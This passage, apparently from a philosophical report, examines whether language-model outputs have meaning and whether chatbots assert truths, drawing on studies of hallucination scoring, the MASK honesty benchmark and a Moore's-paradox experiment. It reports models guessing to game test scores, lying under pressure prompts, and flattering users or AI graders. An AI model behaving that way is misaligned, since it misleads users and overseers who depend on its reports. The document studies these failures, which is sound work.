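Stone and Stojnić reject the premise about intentions even for people. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but, by a slip of the tongue, says "Rats belong to the family Felidae". The contestant loses the point for saying something false about rats, even though they didn't intend to use the word "rats".

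Psychologists explain such slips by the way speakers select words. A concept activates several related entries in the speaker's mental dictionary, and the most active entry is turned into sounds. Stone and Stojnić hold that the selected entry determines which word the speaker has uttered. The word has its conventional meaning, whatever the speaker wanted to say. Two words may look alike but have separate histories. The "racket" used in tennis goes back through French to Arabic, while the "racket" that means noise began in English as an imitation of the sound.

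This account explains Sita's mistake as well as the appeal to intentions does. She was thinking of an animal, so the entry for the animal went forward, and what she said was false. The two explanations differ only when people slip and select a word they don't intend, and there the quiz example supports Stone and Stojnić. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the contestant at least intended to speak English, but that is a general intention, and they introduced Sita to show that a specific one was necessary.

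Pronouns are harder. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." "She" could be either woman, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think only the speaker's intention could settle which. Stone and Stojnić reply that pronouns follow rules about how sentences connect. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling, and to Stanley if the sentence compares two things that happened to him. A speaker's intention can't override these rules, even when it is obvious. "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her" sounds like a mistake, even though everyone can tell who was meant.

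We still need to explain what determines how a model's sentences connect. For people, something about how the sentence is produced might determine this, but it isn't clear that every output of a model has one definite structure. Some outputs may therefore have an indeterminate meaning, which is less serious than having none. Others, such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain", contain no pronoun whose reference depends on an intention.

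Stone and Stojnić conclude that a language model produces real English words, because it selects among learned items whose histories go back through the training text. On their view, the model needn't belong to the community or take part in its conventions, as long as it acts in accord with them. A simple program that retrieved passages and joined them would also produce meaningful sentences.

### Sentences that nobody has written

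A base model also produces sentences that appear nowhere in its training text, and meaningful words don't always form a meaningful sentence. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald ask how a new sentence's content could be borrowed, and they compare several ways text can arise.

| Source of the text | Do single words have content? | Do whole sentences? |
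|---|---|---|
| Wind shapes sand into letters | No | No |
| A program picks words at random from human writing | Yes | No |
| A program picks each word by the one before it | Yes | Probably only short phrases |
| A program takes a human sentence and swaps the name in it | Yes | Yes |
| A photocopier copies a page by accident | Yes | Yes |
| A large language model writes a new sentence | Yes | Yes |

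The program that picks words at random may produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but only by chance. The program that swaps names may produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably keeps the structure of the original sentence. Lederman and Mahowald propose that a new sentence has content if the process that produced it is sensitive to whether its source text is intelligible. A language model meets this condition because it mostly produces intelligible text when trained on intelligible text, and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. The process needn't be sensitive to truth, since a false sentence such as "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is still intelligible.

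Hattiangadi and Schoubye object by imagining a language, English*, with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If English* text had the same statistical patterns as English text, a model trained on it would end up with the same internal numbers and outputs as a model trained on English. They infer that models respond to statistics, not intelligibility.

The English* example does show that a model's internal workings don't determine what its words mean. But a photocopier would also make the same marks from a page of English* as from a page of English, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful. If meaning comes from a word's history, then the model trained on English* prints sentences of English*, just as people on Twin Earth use "water" for their own liquid. A better reason to distinguish the model from the copier is that the model composes new sentences,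 whereas the copier reproduces sentences that somebody composed. Whether intelligibility is enough to give those new sentences meaning is disputable, but the English* example doesn't show that it isn't.

### Names that a model coins

The historical replies work best for old words. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and list some facts. It produced the name "Marion Starlight" for someone who had an important role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it had no history of referring to him. In a case that is harder for these replies, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and describes them. Nobody could have referred to those parts before, because they didn't exist.

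If the content of such names is borrowed, it must come from people other than the writers of the training text. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups as possible sources and argue against each.

- The raters who gave feedback on a chatbot's answers might supply it, but models without such feedback could probably do the task well enough too.
- The developers might, but one team could build a model to talk to people and another could build the same model only to measure the probability of sentences.
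- The user might, but a random generator could produce the same request by chance.
- The readers might, but then a frog that croaked only before rain, with a croak that sounded like "rain", would be speaking English.

Lederman and Mahowald regard the appeal to readers as the most promising of these, though incomplete. An alternative is that the model itself intends the name to refer to Robespierre. This would follow from interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation must be accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances and make predictions easy to derive. Saying that a person wants coffee meets this standard, but saying that an apple wants to reach the ground doesn't, since there is no independent way to tell when the apple wants to. On this view a model could have intentions without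 being conscious. Lederman and Mahowald don't claim that interpretationism is true.

Stone and Stojnić answer with the case of a friend who plays the same game. The friend has Paul Barras, another revolutionary politician, in mind, but gets the history wrong and lists facts that fit Robespierre. Stone and Stojnić think the text is still about Robespierre. The case is good evidence that the person the friend has in mind doesn't fix the reference. But the friend did intend to name somebody, so it doesn't show that a name can refer without any intention. And if the description picks out Robespierre, it does so mostly through old words such as "French Revolution", which have histories. The same may hold for the parts of the picture, if the model introduces them with words like "circle" and "roof". Coined names therefore show that a word's content isn't always copied from earlier uses of that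 word, but the model may still be taking that content entirely from older words.

### Content as make-believe

Mallory accepts that a chatbot's outputs have no literal meaning, but denies that people who treat them as meaningful must be deluded. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that played a therapist, mostly by turning the user's remarks into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched the work for months, asked him to leave the room while she typed. He took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory compares her to a theatregoer who weeps for a character. If she had believed she was talking to a new kind of intelligent being, she would probably have worried about switching it off at night.

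On this account, the output is a prop in a game of make-believe in which users imagine that a speaker produced it. A prop need not have been made for its role, so a banana can be Brutus's dagger in a play. Make-believe can also teach people about the real world. Someone who hears that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines a boot and learns where the town is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain the usefulness of chatbots similarly. On their view, readers give an output "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. After asking about flying mammals, readers take "bat" to mean the animal because the other reading would teach them nothing.

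Mallory applies the account to pocket calculators too, so that a "2" on the display is literally meaningless. This is consistent, but it is hard to accept when we can say instead that the display has borrowed content, as a station timetable does without anyone having to imagine it as a speaker. The pretence account also explains some mistakes poorly. Suppose someone reads a base model's sentence about lightning and shelters under a tree that lightning has already hit. Mallory allows that some users are confused about what they are dealing with, but this person may know exactly where the sentence came from. The simplest explanation is that they read something false and believed it.

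On both views, readers use the conventions of English to work out what the sentence about lightning means, and the system itself doesn't have to be saying that. The views disagree about whether the sentence is false or only false within a game.

### What remains for the norm of truth

If a model's words keep the meanings they have in English, the false sentence "Lightning never strikes the same place twice" has content just as definite as the true sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain". A model trained mainly on the letters of liars would print many more falsehoods, and they would be false because of what the English words mean. So the model's sentences don't get their content from its own conformity to a norm of truth.

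Another kind of conformity may still matter. On Lederman and Mahowald's account, a program must reliably produce text that makes sense before its sentences have any content, which is why the program that picks words at random fails. For both Lewis and Millikan, "Madrid" has its content partly because people have often enough used it to tell one another the truth, so the norm of truth helps give words their content before any model prints them.

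A defender of the practice-based argument can accept all this, since the argument starts from the claim that a practice fixes the content of the moves made in it. But then the next two steps, that the system conforms to the norms and that it therefore takes part in the practice, aren't needed to show that the words have content. They could only help to show that the system itself says something with those words.

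A base model conforms to likely text, and to truth only where the two coincide. It will continue an atlas or a pamphlet arguing that the Earth is flat, depending on which it is given. A clerk who copied out both wouldn't have asserted that the Earth is round or that it is flat. An interpretationist might still look for beliefs in the model, but a belief about the shape of the Earth would explain at most one of the two continuations. The defender can therefore grant that a base model's sentences have content while denying that the model has told anybody anything, but this gives up the claim that a system's words get their content from its conformity to the norm of truth.

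## A chatbot trained to tell the truth

A base model will continue a flat-earth pamphlet as readily as an atlas. To make a chatbot, developers train the model further so that, if a user pastes in the pamphlet and asks what shape the Earth is, it will usually answer that the Earth is round. That training may reward true answers, but it may instead reward answers that raters like or that score well on a test, and each of these rewards would leave the chatbot conforming to a different norm.

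### What the outputs are for

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that something can make assertions only if its outputs have a descriptive function, meaning that they are supposed to be true or informative. A car's fuel gauge has this kind of function because its makers put it there to show how much fuel is left, and it keeps that function even when it sticks at "full". The horn has a function too, but the noises it makes can't be false. Because a thing can fail to perform its function without losing it, a system with a descriptive function can produce false statements that still count as statements.

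Butlin and Viebahn think that base models lack this function, but that further training for correctness, or for "groundedness" (keeping to what source documents support), may give it to them. They add that others must be able to sanction the system, and they think even models with this further training fail that requirement.

Suppose developers give a model a million questions with known answers and strengthen whatever led to the correct ones. This training will preserve a habit of checking the units in a physics problem, because it leads to correct answers, but it won't reinforce a habit of opening with "Great question!" The model will then have the habits it has partly because they produced truths. Millikan explained the beaver's tail slap in the same way, by what such slaps had achieved in the past.

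The explanation changes when the reward comes from people's ratings. If raters don't know when a seventeenth-century treaty was signed and reward the answer that reads better, training preserves the chatbot's habits because they please raters. When every rater knows the facts, or a program can check the sum, the pleasing answer is also the correct one. A single chatbot might therefore have a descriptive function when it does arithmetic and a function closer to pleasing raters when it discusses treaties.

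An answer key can also contain mistakes, and training then rewards the model for repeating them. This doesn't show that the model's function was only to match the key. A mechanic who calibrates a fuel gauge with a faulty dipstick has made a bad gauge, but its function is still to show the fuel level. The developers use the key to get at the truth, and they would correct a wrong entry if they noticed it.

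### Whether ChatGPT aims at truth

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that OpenAI's ChatGPT aims at truth, and they trace this aim to the text the base model learned from. They admit that ChatGPT didn't acquire the aim in either of the familiar ways. The heart aims to circulate blood because natural selection favoured hearts that did so, but ChatGPT has no ancestors. An orange juicer gets its aim from its designers, but ChatGPT's designers wrote only the training procedure and had little control over the network it produced. Still, during training a scoring mechanism kept some settings of the network and discarded others. Cappelen and Dever think that accepting that evolutionary feedback can create aims, but denying that this kind can, favours living things without a reason.

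Cappelen and Dever then have to show that the network aims at truth. They assume that the millions of people who wrote the training text were mostly trying to say something true. Those intentions made the text largely true, and training on it made a network whose output is also largely true. In their view, the intentions both cause this result and help to make truth the network's aim, much as children pick up truth-telling from the talk around them.

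The weak point is what the scoring mechanism rewarded. Selection favoured hearts because they circulated blood, and circulating blood is what we call the heart's aim. Training kept the base model's settings because they made the next word more probable, even when the resulting sentence was false, as with "twice" after "Lightning never strikes the same place". By the same standard, the base model's aim is to produce likely text, and truth is a frequent by-product. Writers' intentions also don't generally pass to whatever learns from their writing. For example, a comedian who studies hundreds of sermons to parody them doesn't thereby acquire the preachers' aim of saving souls.

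Emma Borg objects that the norm for language models' outputs is plausibility rather than truth, because the models mix plausible falsehoods with truths and then make up evidence for the falsehoods. Borg concludes that the outputs have meaning but aren't assertions. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are also biased and talk plenty of nonsense, yet few theorists infer that people don't aim at truth. This is a good answer to an argument from the number of errors, but Borg can argue from the pattern of errors instead. Someone aiming at truth should tend to hesitate when they have no evidence, while a system aiming at plausibility has no reason to, since a made-up date can sound as plausible as a real one.

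Cappelen and Dever also report that ChatGPT, when asked, said it always aims to be truthful. This is poor evidence that it does, because a model trained for approval would give the same answer.

Their general account of aims fits the later stage of training better than the stage they apply it to. If developers reward correct answers, the feedback favours truth, and the comparison with the heart holds. But the same account implies that a chatbot rewarded for approval aims at approval. To find out which aim a chatbot has, we need questions on which the two aims lead to different answers.

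### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek for an obscure fact, Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Errors like this start in the base model. A network can't work out a person's birthday from their name, so it has to memorise it, and one mention is rarely enough. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Further training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but they argue that it often doesn't because of how developers grade answers.

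Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model that is 30 per cent confident of an answer can expect 0.3 points from guessing and nothing from admitting ignorance, so it should guess. Suppose instead that an error costs 3 points. The same guess is now worth 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, and silence is better. In general, with confidence *p* and a penalty of *k* points, answering has an expected score of

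*p* − *k*(1 − *p*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). A tester who wants answers only above a threshold *t* should therefore set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). For a threshold of 75 per cent this gives 3, although the paper misprints it as 2.

| Penalty for an error | Expected score at 30% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
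| 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 700 of 1,000 questions on a test that gives no credit. One answers "I don't know" to the remaining 300, while the other guesses and gets 30 right. The guesser scores 730 to the other's 700, even though it gave 270 false answers and the other gave none. Developers who pick whichever version scores higher will pick the guesser. Kalai and colleagues propose that the instructions of the main tests state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can adjust to it.

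Each row of the table encourages a different norm. With no penalty, the norm is to give the most probable answer, even if it is improbable. With a penalty of 3, it is to answer only when more than 75 per cent sure. Neither is the truth norm, since a model that answers with 80 per cent confidence and is wrong has still followed both. The rows with penalties come closest to the justification norm, with the tester deciding how much justification is enough.

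Human exams have the same incentives, as Kalai and colleagues point out, and people don't accuse a student who guesses of lying. Examiner and student both know that an answer may be a guess, but the user who asks the chatbot for a birthday takes the date as information. So a chatbot could conform perfectly to the norms of exam-taking while its users treat its answers as truth-telling. A defender of the practice-based argument therefore has to show that the system conforms to the norms of truth-telling in particular, not just to those of some practice in which people produce sentences like these.

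### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures guessing directly. For *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, it asks each model 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. The model has to write its own answers but may decline to answer. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't get right, including those it answered partially or not at all.

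In the autumn of 2026 the rate was 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 50 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11 per cent at its high reasoning setting but 4 per cent at medium, so the rate can depend on the setting as well as the model.

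A model can have a high hallucination rate and still answer most questions correctly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79 per cent of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it must have been wrong on about 12 per cent and given a partial answer or none on about 9. That makes its hallucination rate roughly 57 per cent. By this measure it guesses about as readily as GPT-6.2 Astra, but it gives a wrong answer to only about one question in eight because it knows most of the answers. A model that always replied "I don't know" would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8 per cent.

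A speaker can likewise satisfy the norm "assert only what is true" by staying silent. But the practice of truth-telling also needs people to volunteer what they know, because others learn nothing from someone who never speaks. The net score reflects this need better than the hallucination rate does.

The test also can't distinguish a guess from an honest mistake. When Maria's inventory of watches was wrong for once, she told her guest something false on good grounds. The same mistake by a model would count toward its hallucination rate just as an invented answer would. The rate measures conformity to the truth norm and is only indirect evidence of whether a model conforms to the norm of justification.

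Still, the results show that developers can change how a model responds when it lacks information without changing the information it has. The rate fell from 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra was first 4.2 and then 2 per cent. A gap this wide suggests that the two organisations measured different things, so a rate means little without a description of the test.

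Grading has begun to change too. Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests into an overall index, in which accuracy on these factual questions counts for 10 per cent and avoiding wrong answers for 5 per cent. Even the smaller weight can discourage guessing. If a model gets three-quarters of the questions right, the 5 per cent depends only on the remaining quarter, so each wrong answer lowers the index by twice as much as a right one raises it through accuracy. If such a model rarely guesses, a further guess improves its score on these two components only when its confidence is above about two-thirds. Most of the index still depends on whether a model completes its tasks.

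### What a model states and what it believes

A model may give a false answer because it has no better one, in which case it is guessing, or it may give a false answer to a question it would answer correctly on another occasion. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a test designed to distinguish these two failures. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a plain matter of fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent (it was 11.4 per cent).

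The researchers first give the model a pressure prompt, a realistic request that makes a false statement useful, such as one for a press statement or a grant proposal. They then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions for yes-or-no matters. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers count them as the model's belief. If they don't, the researchers record that it has none. Another language model identifies which answer each response commits to. When the researchers checked 150 examples by hand, their results matched the automatic ones 86.4 per cent of the time.

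The researchers call the model accurate if its belief matches the facts, and say it lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief. They count evasive answers as neither honest nor lies. Because their definition of lying doesn't involve the facts, a model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was below 5 per cent, and writes under pressure that it was above, counts as having lied even though what it wrote is true. The benchmark therefore tests the belief norm, whereas Artificial Analysis tests something closer to the truth norm.

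*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes six types of prompt that pressure a model to say false things. They include requests for invented statistics, requests to continue a draft containing falsehoods, and tests of whether the model sticks to a falsehood it has already produced.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models from early 2025 or before, all now several generations old. Lying rates in their main table ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2, and no model was plainly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Greater knowledge didn't bring greater honesty in these models, and we can't infer one from the other in later models either.

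These results are less clear as evidence about assertion. If an employee drafts a false press release on the boss's orders, we may blame the employee for helping to deceive the public, but the company makes the false statement. Many of the prompts put the model in the employee's position. Ren and colleagues build the intent to mislead into the situation and don't check for it in the model. Their results show that models will write what they would deny if asked neutrally, but it takes a further argument to show that the models assert it.

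Agreeing with a mistaken user is a more direct case, because the user asks a question and wants to know the answer. Suppose someone writes that she is sure bats are birds and asks whether she is right. A chatbot rewarded for truth should answer that bats are mammals, while one rewarded for approval has some incentive to agree. In 2022 tests cited by Ren and colleagues, Perez and colleagues found that language models changed their answers to appeal to different audiences. What a model's states represent about bats presumably stays the same whatever the user believes, so if the answer changes with her opinion, something besides those states is controlling it.

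Developers now often have other models grade answers, so the audience may also be a program. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in November 2026, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, that GPT-6.2 Astra seemed very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. This is one user's impression, not a measurement. If it is right, the model still follows a norm of approval even when the approval comes from another program.

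### A norm in writing

Developers can also write down the norm they want. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a document used in training that describes how Claude should act and why. The constitution's standard of honesty is stricter than most people's. Claude should not tell even white lies, such as praising a present it dislikes, although it may keep an opinion to itself. It should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true and convey no more confidence than it has.

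The word "sincerely" limits the norm's scope. Anthropic distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides know don't express the speaker's own view. If a user asks Claude to write a persuasive essay, list counterarguments or play a role, Claude doesn't break the norm by writing something false, though other parts of the constitution may still forbid the text as harmful. But a user who sincerely wants to know whether she is talking to an AI should get a true answer, even during a role-play.

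This limit is sensible, and any account of human truth-telling needs one too, because an actor who announces on stage that the castle is burning isn't lying to the audience. Conforming to the norm therefore takes more than producing true sentences. The system has to keep track of which practice it is engaged in throughout the conversation, and notice when the user has left the game. The parrot that squawks "red" can't do that, and neither can a base model that treats every text as something to continue.

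The norm is a version of the belief norm, so it presupposes that Claude has beliefs and makes assertions. Writing the norm down can't make either true. A philosopher who thinks that Claude has no beliefs could still read the norm as a demand for consistency between what Claude outputs in a sincere context and what it outputs when nobody is pressing it either way. Ren and colleagues use the second kind of output to define belief for their benchmark.

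Whether training on the document makes Claude follow the norm or only conform to it depends partly on how the document is used. If developers or a grading program use it to score answers, they apply the norm, and the model ends up with habits that fit it. Sellars described the parrot's trainer in much the same way. If the model has the text before it and works out what honesty requires in a new case, the norm's content helps produce the answer. That is closer to following the norm, even though the model also learned how to apply the text through training, as people learn from teachers.

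One could test this by changing the text. If Anthropic replaced the passage on white lies with one that permitted them, and Claude began to praise bad poems, the passage must have been guiding it. But the same result would count against Claude's being committed to honesty, since an honest person wouldn't start lying because someone had edited the rules. A system that conforms to whatever rules the document contains resembles the chess program that enforces any rule its programmer types in. Haugeland wanted a commitment to the norm itself, which would sometimes mean objecting to the edit. A system that kept to the old standard and gave reasons for it would come closer to that, although its developers might find it harder to correct.

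### What carries over to new cases

Any record of a model's answers fits more than one norm, but testing the model on new kinds of cases can rule some of them out. Similarly, a learner driver who has practised only on one street, where the traffic light is next to a bakery, may have learned to stop at red lights or merely to stop beside the bakery, and we can find out which by watching them drive across town.

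Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) ran comparisons of this kind in *Teaching Claude Why*, using older Claude models and a test in which the model itself faced fictional dilemmas and could misbehave. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on the test, but not its behaviour in separate audits. When the model was instead trained to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas of their own, its misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though those situations were quite different from the ones in the test. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped.

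The first method seems to have taught something like "behave well in scenes of this sort", while the second seems to have taught something that applies both to another person's dilemma and to the model's own. Giving advice involves saying why one course is better than another, and the same reason can apply to cases that look nothing alike. The result therefore bears on the difference between conforming to a norm and following it. If a norm's reasons explain why a model's behaviour extends from one kind of case to another, the norm is more than a description of a pattern that trainers put there.

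These experiments are limited evidence about truth-telling, because they concerned misbehaviour in general, and a model that scores near zero on one test may still misbehave elsewhere. Such success is also not typical. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A chatbot might therefore learn to admit ignorance about birthdays but still invent court cases.

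A comparable experiment for truth-telling would reward a model for honesty in a few subjects and then test it in others, with some users who are mistaken and some who want flattery. If the model stayed honest throughout, "it learned to state what its evidence supports" would explain its behaviour much better than "it learned to please". The two explanations would still predict the same behaviour with an audience pleased only by well-supported statements, but the difference would hardly matter to that audience.

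### What reliability would settle

Suppose developers train a chatbot whose sincere statements are as reliably true as those of a good encyclopaedia. Readers then have better grounds for believing "The Danube flows into the Black Sea" when the chatbot prints it than when a base model does, but the sentence means the same thing in both cases.

Reliability alone doesn't give the system content of its own either. The editors of an encyclopaedia could store a million checked sentences in a table that matches each question to its answer. The table would be more reliable than any current chatbot, but all its content would come from the editors. The chatbot may differ from the table in how it became reliable. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models have intrinsic meaning, which is roughly what this report calls own content, and that models trained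 on human feedback are the most promising cases. On their view, such a model doesn't need a camera or a body, because feedback can connect its internal states to the world. If raters reward the answer about the Danube because it describes the river's course correctly, the course itself helps explain why training preserved the internal state that produced the answer.

This argument is only as strong as the link between reward and truth. Where raters can't tell a true answer from a plausible one, the world has no such influence on which internal states survive training. Training that rewards checked answers would strengthen the case, as would evidence that the same internal state guides a model's answers across many subjects and audiences. The source of a chatbot's reliability, rather than its score, therefore bears on whether it has content of its own, and two chatbots with identical scores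 might differ in this respect.

A system might have states with their own content without asserting anything. A bee's dance represents where the nectar is, but a bee that dances for the wrong place hasn't made a false assertion. A chatbot that reliably conforms to the norm of truth, and has states whose function is to track truth, meets the first of Butlin and Viebahn's requirements for assertion. Whether the chatbot itself asserts anything about the Danube's course also depends on its relation to what it says and on what happens to it when it turns out to be wrong.

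## Moore's paradox as a test of language models

The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, since it often rains without my believing it, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. G. E. Moore discussed this puzzle in 1942, using a similar sentence about having gone to the pictures. Philosophers now call the puzzle Moore's paradox and such sentences Moorean. The paradox can be used to test whether a language model treats assertion as binding the speaker.

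### Why the sentence is absurd

The Moorean sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true, unlike "It is raining, but it isn't". It describes anyone who sits in a windowless room during a shower and assumes that the weather is fine. The same facts sound ordinary in the past tense ("It was raining, but I didn't believe that it was") or when said about somebody else. The fault therefore lies in asserting the sentence, not in its content. Moore's own explanation, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people who assert something imply that they believe it, so the first half of the sentence implies a belief that the second half denies.

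Reading a sentence aloud, unlike asserting it, does not imply that the reader believes it. A pupil who reads "It is raining" from a worksheet and adds "but I don't believe that" has said nothing odd, because reading only requires saying what is printed.

In *A Commitment-Theoretic Account of Moore's Paradox*, Woods traces the absurdity to commitments rather than beliefs. "I promise to collect you, but I won't" is just as baffling, although it denies a future action and not a state of mind. Woods holds that a speaker who promises or asserts takes on a commitment, and that listeners presume the speaker means to. If the speaker immediately denies meeting it, listeners can't work out what the speaker was trying to do. An insincere speaker is still committed, since an insincere promise still binds.

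To respond correctly to a Moorean sentence, a system has to distinguish asserting it from reading it out, and reject only the assertion. Information about what sentences mean isn't enough, because it gives the system no reason to reject the sentence at all. Adding information about which strings of words people avoid doesn't solve the problem, because the system would then reject the sentence even when somebody was reading it out.

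### Robin and the side gate

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (October 2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, ran the first test of this kind on language models. They used 12 models: Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. Each answered both with and without step-by-step reasoning. From 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", the researchers made three kinds of sentence for a character called Robin:

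- a coherent one ("The side gate is closed, but that's okay");
- a Moorean one ("The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that");
- a contradiction ("The side gate is closed, but it isn't").

They then asked whether what Robin said made sense. Overall, the models accepted the coherent sentences most often, the Moorean ones less often and the contradictions least often. Only Haiku 5.5 with reasoning departed from this order.

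In six experiments with 600 participants, van Elswyk and Rubio-Fernández (2026, *Moore perspective-taking*) found that people rank the sentences in the same way. The order held whether the sentences came from a person or from an artificial agent such as ChatGPT. People may expect a chatbot to vouch for what it says, or they may find such sentences bad whoever produces them.

A model might have memorised that sentences ending in "but I don't believe that" are bad. To test this, Zheng and colleagues wrote three paraphrases of the second half, such as "but I don't think it is", and two versions that separated the halves with other material, such as a remark that the back gate is closed too. No family of models accepted the new versions more often than the original, though a few individual models did.

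The reading-aloud test kept the wording the same but varied whether the speaker was reading aloud or asserting. A teacher asks each pupil to read out the sentence on a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet has "The side gate is closed" on it, and Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." In the comparison case there is no worksheet and the teacher asks only for a comment, so Robin is asserting. One control was the coherent sentence, in case the classroom setting made every sentence sound better. The other was "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which is Moorean but isn't on the worksheet.

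| Sentence | Change in acceptance with reasoning | Change without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean, read from the worksheet | +53 points | +40 points |
| Coherent | +6 points | +15 points |
| Moorean, not on the worksheet | −4 points | +10 points |

The classroom setting alone explains little of the increase. Most of the models distinguished words Robin was reading from words she was putting forward as true.

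### What Robin would say and what a listener infers

The second half of the study was about how the models reach these judgements. Someone who hears Robin speak can work out which situation she is in by considering what she would say in each. If she would never say "the gate is closed" while believing it open, then hearing her say it rules that situation out. Zheng and colleagues tested whether models reason this way by eliciting the two parts of the reasoning separately.

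For the speaker half, they described a situation to the model and asked how likely Robin was to say each of four things: that the gate is closed, that it isn't, that she doesn't know, or the Moorean sentence. For the listener half, they gave the model only Robin's words and asked how likely each of 12 situations was. If the model interprets Robin's words by reasoning about what she would say in each situation, it should attribute the Moorean sentence only to situations where its own speaker ratings gave her some chance of saying it.

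The speaker ratings are also evidence of which norm of assertion best fits the models' judgments about Robin. Suppose she has just checked the gate and it looked closed, but she can't shake off a feeling that it's open, and believes it. The justification norm lets her say that it's closed, while the belief norm lets her say that it isn't closed, against her own evidence. Nearly every model rated the second statement as something she might say. Across all 12 situations, the belief norm best fitted the ratings from Haiku and the Qwen and Gemma families, while both norms fitted the ratings from the K2 models with reasoning equally well.

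This is weaker evidence about norms than it looks, because the question was how likely Robin was to say something, not whether she ought to. People who believe a gate is open usually say so, and a model could predict that whatever it had learned about the norm of assertion.

The two halves often did not match. These are some of the ratings from Haiku 5.5 with reasoning, converted to percentages. An even split would give each of the four utterances 25 per cent in the middle column and each of the 12 situations about 8 per cent in the last.

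| Robin's situation | Chance that she says the Moorean sentence | Weight of this situation once she has said it |
|---|---|---|
| She has no evidence and no view | 1% | 3% |
| The gate looked closed, but a feeling makes her believe it's open | 7% | 15% |
| She is reading from notes that she thinks are wrong | 16% | 12% |
| She is teasing a worried friend | 18% | 12% |

Zheng and colleagues set a threshold for each model to filter out noise. Haiku's 7 per cent falls below it, so they count Robin as not saying the sentence in that situation. Yet no other situation got more weight as an explanation of the sentence. When the models answered without reasoning, such false positives made up 2 to 34 per cent of the ruled-out situations, depending on the family. With reasoning, they made up 27 to 58 per cent. The opposite mismatch, rejecting the sentence where Robin would say it, was rarer, at 0 to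 25 per cent without reasoning, and reasoning changed these rates by at most 11 points. Only one model, K2 36B-A4B, showed no mismatch in either mode.

The threshold exaggerates some of these mismatches. A good listener also considers how common each situation is. Haiku's figures for the misleading feeling and the notes are consistent with an assumption that such feelings are nearly three times as common as reading from doubtful notes, since (15 ÷ 7) ÷ (12 ÷ 16) is about 2.9. Other mismatches are harder to explain this way. Gemma 31B gave teasing 10 per cent of the weight as an explanation, although its estimate of the chance that a teasing Robin would say the sentence rounds to zero.

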